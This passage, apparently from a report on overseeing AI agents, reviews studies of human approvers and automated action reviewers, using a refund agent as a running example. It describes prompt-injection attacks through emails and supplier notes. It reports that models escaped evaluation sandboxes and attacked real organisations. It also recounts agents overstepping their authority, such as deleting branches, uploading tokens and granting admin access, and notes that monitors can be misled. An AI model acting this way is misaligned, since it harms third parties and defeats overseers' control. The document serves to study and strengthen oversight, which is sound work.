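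Attackers also learn after the test is over. The refund test allowed each simulated attacker one email, but a real thief can send another if the first fails, or reuse a successful one until somebody notices. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios because fixed tests go out of date quickly, and Apollo intends to test reviewers again when new versions appear. A clean result applies only to the version of the agent, instructions and tools that was tested, so a company should repeat the test when any of these change.

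Passing an attack test doesn't show whether an agent makes ordinary mistakes. An agent that ignored every hostile message could still refund the wrong one of two customers with the same name. The runs without planted content measure such mistakes separately. Shadow mode, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls it, also measures them. The agent works on real inputs while the surrounding software blocks any action with an outside effect. Here, the agent would prepare refunds from today's real mail, and the company would compare its list with an employee's.

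A test in which no attacks succeed also doesn't show that a change to the plan helped. Shaw calculated that reliably detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 35% would take 62 attack scenarios for each version. Detecting a difference between rates near zero takes far more scenarios. If two versions of the refund plan both survive 50 attacks, the approver should choose between them on other grounds, such as which one gives the agent fewer permissions.

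### When the test reaches real systems

An attack test invites an agent to do harm, so a leak in the sandbox can turn the test into a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

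These evaluations tested hacking ability, not resistance to prompt injection. Each gave the model a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to retrieve. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open without either company knowing. The models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

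In four of the six runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model couldn't reach its intended target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

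Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is therefore no substitute for isolating it, and may make a leak worse because the agent has less reason to hesitate. The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. A company can't rely on the agent to notice that its targets are real.

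Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. *CodeIPI*, a prompt-injection test for coding agents from the UK government's AI Security Institute, isolates the agent in a container with no outgoing network connection, and the secrets planted for it to leak are fake.

Before the first refund run, somebody should try to reach the real bank, the real mail server and an outside website from inside the sandbox, and confirm that all three attempts fail. Blocking connections would not have been enough in OpenAI's case, because the models broke through the barrier. The sandbox should therefore also contain no password that the real bank would accept, and no account number or email address that could belong to a real person, so that an agent that gets out can't pay anyone.

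## Experiments with people who approve agent actions

A company that has estimated a plan's risk and tested the plan against simulated attacks in a sandbox may still leave the final decision to an employee. That employee is a useful safeguard only if they notice problems. In recent experiments, people caught between 14% and 76% of the problems they faced, depending partly on what they could see and probably also on how often problems came up.

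### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

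The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The published counts are enough to work out every combination:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had to pass both a person and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone, and 76 points more than a person alone.

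The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If they and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore understate the risk, as with the account checks in the fault tree.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic ran it to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this experiment.

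The main limit in applying the 13.6% figure to high-stakes approvals is that the dangerous command appeared among routine prompts. An employee who opens a request to release forty payments knows that the decision matters and may read it more carefully. The figure is good evidence that people miss dangers while clicking through routine prompts, but little evidence of how well they review one important list. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

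### Approval fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate did not change with session length. People who have to approve many actions pay less attention to each one, an effect known as approval fatigue. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of why they missed so many.

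Some people avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, for example by turning on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything without asking. They accepted the risk rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session.

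In 31 reports, the prompt did not include enough information for the user to judge the request. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" allows any code in that file to run. Paying closer attention would not solve this, because the prompt doesn't show what the command will do.

An obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

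One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, for participants to decide. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided what to ask about | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved, when asked |
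|---|---|---|
| Nobody: people saw every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People did not make better decisions when they saw fewer prompts. In the second group, seven of every ten prompts were for actions the user had not requested, yet people approved almost half of these actions. The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to develop, so filtering could still help someone who would otherwise face hundreds.

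Overall, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who saw everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions.

Yan can't say why. The people in this group saw prompts only for actions covered by their own "ask" rules, so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

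An unrequested action is also not necessarily harmful, so the 40.3% is not a miss rate for dangerous actions. Of the people who saw every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### A permitted action that completes a forbidden workflow

Even an attentive approver can't judge an action if the approval prompt leaves out the reason it is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

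This request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The refund agent could cause the same problem by replacing a customer's stored account number with a thief's and then asking to pay "the account on file".

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make such connections visible. It follows four principles:

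- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record, not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the approval, the software checks the action again.
- **Combine the steps into a consequence.** One statement above the buttons connects the proposed action to the earlier steps that matter.
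- **Make every claim checkable.** The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence.

For the refunds, the statement might be: "The agent changed customer 1187's account number to one from an email that arrived today. This payment would go to the new account." The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the original request.

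Hossain and colleagues tested four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe. The first screen had only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the full log but organised them around the action's consequence.

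| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions with the short description, 39 with the full log and 29 with the ledger. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the facts rather than organising them. After adjustment for differences such as task type, the approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger probably helps, but the study is too small to rule out that it makes no difference or is slightly worse than the log.

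The ledger also helped only slightly more with the problem that inspired it, unsafe actions that depended on earlier steps, than with actions that were visibly wrong on their own. Compared with the log, it reduced approvals of the first kind from 29 of 80 to 22 (about 9 percentage points) and of the second kind from 10 of 40 to 7 (7.5 points). When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short for such cases and that a diagram of the steps might work better.

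More information also made people more likely to refuse legitimate actions. Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 actions, ten of them unsafe. At the rates in the study, an approver who saw the ledger instead of the short description would stop about three more unsafe actions, but would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend roughly twice as long on each decision. That trade-off is reasonable for large payments, where the agent can answer a question and request approval again, but excessive for actions the company can easily undo. The real benefit could be smaller, because someone who sees one unsafe action in a hundred may be less alert than someone who sees one in two.

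### The monitor behind the ledger

The volunteers always saw correct consequence statements, but in real use, software has to produce them. The ledger's monitor records what the agent actually does and tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor counts everything that went into it as a source. The raw invoice rows therefore still count as a source of report.csv, whatever the agent calls the file.

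Before an important action, the monitor compares the predicted effect with the user's restrictions and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign that the action is safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 scripted violations. It flagged 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It also flagged five of 120 harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two. When it relied on general warnings about sensitive actions instead of the restrictions in the user's original request, it caught 37.5% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2%, and raised more false alarms.

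The monitor can also act as an automatic gate that blocks both violations and unknowns. With an agent built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the gate cut attacked runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 52 of 120 to six, while completed harmless runs fell only from 104 to 100. The agent had proposed violations in 58 of the attacked runs, so about 10% of those still ended in an unauthorised effect. In the human study, people using the ledger approved 24% of the unsafe actions. The cases were different, but the comparison suggests that software should block clear violations instead of only describing them to a person.

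This depends on complete records. When some events were missing, the monitor caught 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless runs that were completed to 76.7%. A refund agent that works partly through a supplier's website, where the company can't record everything, would have this problem.

### Displays that create false confidence

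If the monitor misses a violation, a tidy but incomplete consequence statement might reassure the approver. Nobody has tested this with the ledger, and Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong statements. There is already some evidence from a similar display.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing a web-browsing agent's finished tasks, rather than approving its actions beforehand. In an early study, 12 employees of a technology company used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of the six people noticed.

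A second study compared shorter displays. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But several people who accepted wrong answers said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong number.

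Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the most useful features into a new display and tested it with 12 other people. Green ticks marked the requirements the agent had met according to its own record, and each requirement linked to the supporting text and screenshots. Each person judged four results with the old display and four with the new one, and half the results were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
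|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display made people faster and more confident, but the published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 errors with each display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people wrongly rejected two correct results with the old display and none with the new one. With so few people, the exact size of these effects is uncertain. The ticks could mislead people because the display gave a tick to requirements that the agent had wrongly recorded as met.

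In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence without a special display. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

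People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. One defect resembled a mistake in the refund job. The code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

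People did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they ran a targeted check that produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. Asking approvers whether they checked the payment list is therefore less useful than asking them to compare each account number with an independent source.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded people's eye movements, heart activity and breathing to see whether these could reveal a lapse in attention. People who fixed a defect moved their eyes less on average, but the differences disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures either. So a company can't yet use these measurements to tell whether an approver is really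 reviewing a plan.

The time people spent on a task was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Someone who releases forty payments after five seconds clearly hasn't checked them, but even a ten-minute review may have focused on the wrong thing.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but the effect, if real, would help explain why approvers become careless with an agent that is usually right.

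### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

People can also watch an agent as it works and step in when needed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people supervising an agent with people using websites themselves. The websites had manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or terms hidden in long text.

Averaged over the 16 kinds of manipulation, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising an agent. The largest gain was for harmful default settings, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. The published rates show that avoidance was higher under supervision in ten tasks, the same in four and lower in two, although Tang and colleagues describe supervision as an improvement in 14. In one of the two tasks where avoidance was lower, a site forced users to register, and the rate fell from 40%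 to 25%.

The supervisors reported noticing less manipulation than the people working alone, so better recognition doesn't explain why they did better. They often avoided a trap by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This is a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't protect them if the agent did something harmful that looked normal.

Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One, describing a product the agent had clicked on, said, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling. An employee reviewing the refund list could make the same mistake by checking every payee but not whether any valid claimants are missing. The approval screen could help by listing the claims the agent rejected.

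When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. This differs from how Anthropic's testers behaved and supports the idea that people take an occasional, obviously important request more seriously than a routine prompt. But Tang and colleagues did not show that participants would have caught a planted danger.

### Where the experiments agree

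The share of problems people caught varied widely between the experiments that measured it:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the problems were | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with hidden defects | Two of six tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Proposed actions | Half | 45% |
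| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, either display | Finished answers | Half | 54% |
| Yan, every action shown | Proposed actions | Seven of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | Proposed actions | Half | 76% |

People caught the smallest share of problems where problems were rarest. Rarity is a plausible cause, because people who keep approving harmless actions learn to expect another, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Real refund lists would rarely contain a theft, so a company should not assume that its approvers will catch 76% of bad lists just because volunteers caught 76% when half of the actions were unsafe.

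In several of the experiments, people's own impressions were a poor guide to how well they had done. The programmers were confident in code that had defects, and the new display made reviewers more confident about answers they had misjudged. In Yan's experiment, people in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including the group that blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Surveying approvers will show a company whether they like the process, but to find out whether it works, the company could plant a few harmless test cases among the real requests and count how many the approvers catch.

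In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people who regularly use agents about different ways that agents can fail them. Participants thought the failures they considered most severe would also be the hardest to notice. The survey gathered opinions about described situations and did not test what people notice, but the results suggest that approvers could catch a smaller share of the most serious failures than of failures overall.

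### Would a risk estimate or an attack report help?

None of these experiments showed approvers a numerical failure probability or a report on simulated attacks. *AURA* (2025) proposes a framework that gives each action a numerical risk score and lets human operators inspect the scores, change the thresholds or override the result. A search of papers published since June 2025 found similar proposals, but no experiment on whether the numbers improve approvals.

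The nearest evidence suggests that risk estimates could either help or hurt approvers. The volunteers in the ledger study made fewer unsafe approvals when they had more relevant facts, and a high risk estimate could help a busy approver decide which list to read carefully. But a low estimate could have the same effect as a green tick. If a reviewing model estimates a 2% risk because it has missed a forged account number, the approver may spend less time looking for one. This is a realistic concern because models often overestimate an agent's chance of success.

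An attack report may be more useful than a number alone because it can give the approver something to check, as the ledger's consequence statement does. An approver who read the report on the refund attacks, for example, would know to look for changed customer records. But the report describes only simulated mailboxes, and an approver might mistake a good result for proof that today's list is clean.

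An experiment could show the same refund lists to four groups of approvers. One group would see no risk information, and the others would see a failure probability, an attack report, or both. Some of the probabilities should be deliberately wrong, to test whether approvers notice. Bad lists should be rare, and the researchers should count both the bad lists that people approve and the legitimate ones they refuse.

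Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose people approved 32.5% of unsafe actions with one display and 24.2% with another, the rates observed for the full log and the ledger. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 455 decisions about unsafe actions for each display, even if the decisions were independent. The ledger study had 120. If each approver saw only one bad list, as in Anthropic's experiment, comparing four displays would take about 1,800 people.

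## Automated reviewers in daily use

People who click through routine prompts miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did, so some companies let a model approve actions instead. Anthropic and OpenAI offer automated reviewers in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and Meta uses one to decide which code changes can go live without human review. The records from these reviewers cover far more actions than any experiment, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain which actions were dangerous.

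### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which agents took more initiative than the user wanted. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Auto mode is meant to stop such actions without asking the user about every harmless one.

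Claude Code allows some routine actions, such as reading a file, without further review. It sends others, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it moves to a second stage, where it reasons step by step about the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip this slower check.

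The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and leaving out the outputs protects the classifier from hostile text in web pages and files. A separate probe scans those outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

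Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can't trace where a value came from. In the refund job, it would see a payment to a particular account, but not the contents of the customer file or the email that supplied the account number. It could object to a payment nobody had asked for, but it couldn't tell whether the account belonged to the customer or to a thief.

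The classifier checks each action against more than twenty blocking rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, the request "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, it ends the run instead.

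Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denials. For example, a company that issues refunds might add one for any change to a customer's stored account number.

### The error rates from March 2026

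Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

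The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also more than doubles the share of real dangerous actions that get through. This is a sensible tradeoff for ordinary coding, where people would turn off a reviewer that constantly blocked actions. For large payments, a company might prefer to keep the cautious first stage and have a person examine whatever it flags.

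The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions. If the actions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In the refund job, it could treat "refund everyone we overcharged" as permission to edit customers' account details.

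Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

### What has changed since March

On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

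Since Apollo Research's simulated attacks, the classifier has received more information about its surroundings, including any unsaved changes that a command could discard. This makes up for some of the missing tool outputs without exposing it to everything the agent has read. For the refunds, a program could similarly report to the reviewer whether each account matches the customer file and when someone last changed it.

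The 0.4% and 17% error rates describe an older version of auto mode, because Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include new rates for the March datasets. The announcement describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, an agent tried to grant full administrative control when the user had asked for read-only access to billing. These cases show that auto mode can prevent serious harm, but they don't measure how often it does.

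The announcement also cites, as evidence that auto mode is useful, that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto have included a block since mid-May. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. The Gusto figure is therefore weak evidence unless someone also checks how many blocks were justified.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

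Codex normally works inside what OpenAI calls a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. Changes made in this sandbox affect the user's real files, unlike changes in the sandboxes used for trial runs, which are copies. The agent has to request approval for any action beyond these limits. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, decides whether to approve the request.

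Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

The documentation page OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what the reviewer receives and what happens after a denial:

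| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those outside a set of routine actions | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| Does the reviewer receive tool outputs? | No | Yes, where relevant |
| When repeated denials stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| Can the user override a denial? | Not a hard denial, without leaving auto mode | For one retry of the same action, which the reviewer can still refuse |

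Auto-review can also look up missing information with read-only checks, but it rarely does. In the refund example, it might notice that the account number in the email differs from the one in the customer file, unless the forgery misled it too.

Review at the boundary also lets mistakes build up before anyone checks them. The refund agent could add a wrong account to the payment list without leaving its sandbox. The reviewer could not notice until the agent asked to contact the bank, and then only if the request included the list.

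OpenAI (2026) describes combining the automated reviewer with a list of permitted websites, rules for particular commands, and logs that help security staff work out why an agent did something unusual.

### What the snapshot of 10,000 actions measures

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agents carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked to go beyond it for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 requests and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, the agents would have interrupted users 720 times.

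These figures measure how convenient the reviewer is, not how safe, because a reviewer that approved everything would have caused no interruptions. We can't tell from the snapshot whether the seven denials were justified or how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. If all seven were justified and the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests, it probably approved about one dangerous request. If it catches only half, it probably approved about seven.

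OpenAI's usability figure has a similar weakness. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but people also approve many dangerous requests.

Dangerous actions are scarce in OpenAI's own records, so Trębacz and colleagues used test cases to measure safety. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run harmful code, steal secrets or upload data. Including deletions and data tampering lowered the rate for prompt injections to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the additional misses were not serious.

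The reviewer's recall was 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so a reviewer can score well even if it objects only after some of the damage is done.

Auto-review's higher recall doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, because its 90.3% comes from artificial cases and auto mode's 83% comes from real ones. Auto mode's recall on artificial data leaks was 94.3%, but those cases also differed from the ones used to test Auto-review.

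Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Human and automated attackers have misled it into approving commands. It also isn't designed to stop a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage without leaving the sandbox.

### What people reject and what flagged sessions contain

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is a reason to have people review whole plans, since they seem more willing to object to those. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, and they have little reason to reject a prompt to run a routine test. The 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people would notice a forged account number in a plan.

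Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 43% of active command-line users have rules that in practice let the agent run almost any code. Without an automated reviewer, these people would probably let their agents act with no review.

Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

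Users chose their own mode, so this gap doesn't establish that auto mode prevented harm. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have done their riskiest work in manual sessions. That would raise the manual figure even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

The gap could also come from how sessions are flagged. Suppose the two modes have the same number of sessions, and ten sessions in each contain serious harm. The safety systems flag all of these, along with 150 harmless manual sessions and 410 harmless auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 10 of 160 flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 10 of 420 flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%), even though it was equally common in both modes.

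The true advantage could instead be larger than the figures suggest, because auto mode lets agents work for longer and so gives them more opportunities to do harm. Anthropic could find out by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all the sessions. It should also publish the number of sessions so readers can judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.

### An independent test on 128 ambiguous tasks

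*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but an ambiguous scope. Its 128 prompts involved deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", while similar jobs belonged to other people or other tickets. Some prompts named the exact job, and others only hinted at what the user wanted.

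Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated environments with imitation tools. Another Claude model labelled each of the agent's 253 attempts to change something, using fixed rules for which targets the user had authorised. A human annotator agreed with the model on 44 of 50 labels.

Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of 111 safe actions. The agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the overall benefit was small.

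Some of the actions never reached the classifier, which raised the miss rate. But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%). The gap between these results and Anthropic's 17% must therefore have other causes.

The main reason the two rates differ is probably the choice of cases. A person had noticed something wrong with each of Anthropic's 52 actions, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets close together. For example, cancelling a colleague's job looks almost the same as cancelling one's own, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool outputs that show who owns the job. Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two rates describe different kinds of work.

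More caution alone would not solve this problem. On tasks involving important production systems, the miss rate was lower than on less important ones (74.7% versus 88.1%), but the false-alarm rate was higher (34.8% versus 9.2%).

The 81% miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. One of the four kinds of task accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the rate would be 64%. The test also used only one agent model and the April version of auto mode. Still, the tasks represent mistakes like paying the wrong one of two customers with the same name, so the test is a warning for companies with refund agents that a reviewer can do well on obvious overreach and still miss this kind of error.

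### RADAR and the changes that need no human

Meta's RADAR system uses risk scores to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. Adams, Banga and colleagues report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that AI agents have helped increase the number of changes per developer by 51% in a year, faster than people can review them.

RADAR first applies fixed rules, which exclude changes to certain sensitive code. For most types of change, a machine-learning model then produces a Diff Risk Score, which ranks the change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. Human-written changes normally have to be among the safest 5%. The threshold is 20% for most automated sources and 50% for those with a good record. A language model also reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and rate its confidence as at least 8 out of 10. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a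 person.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into Meta's code. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

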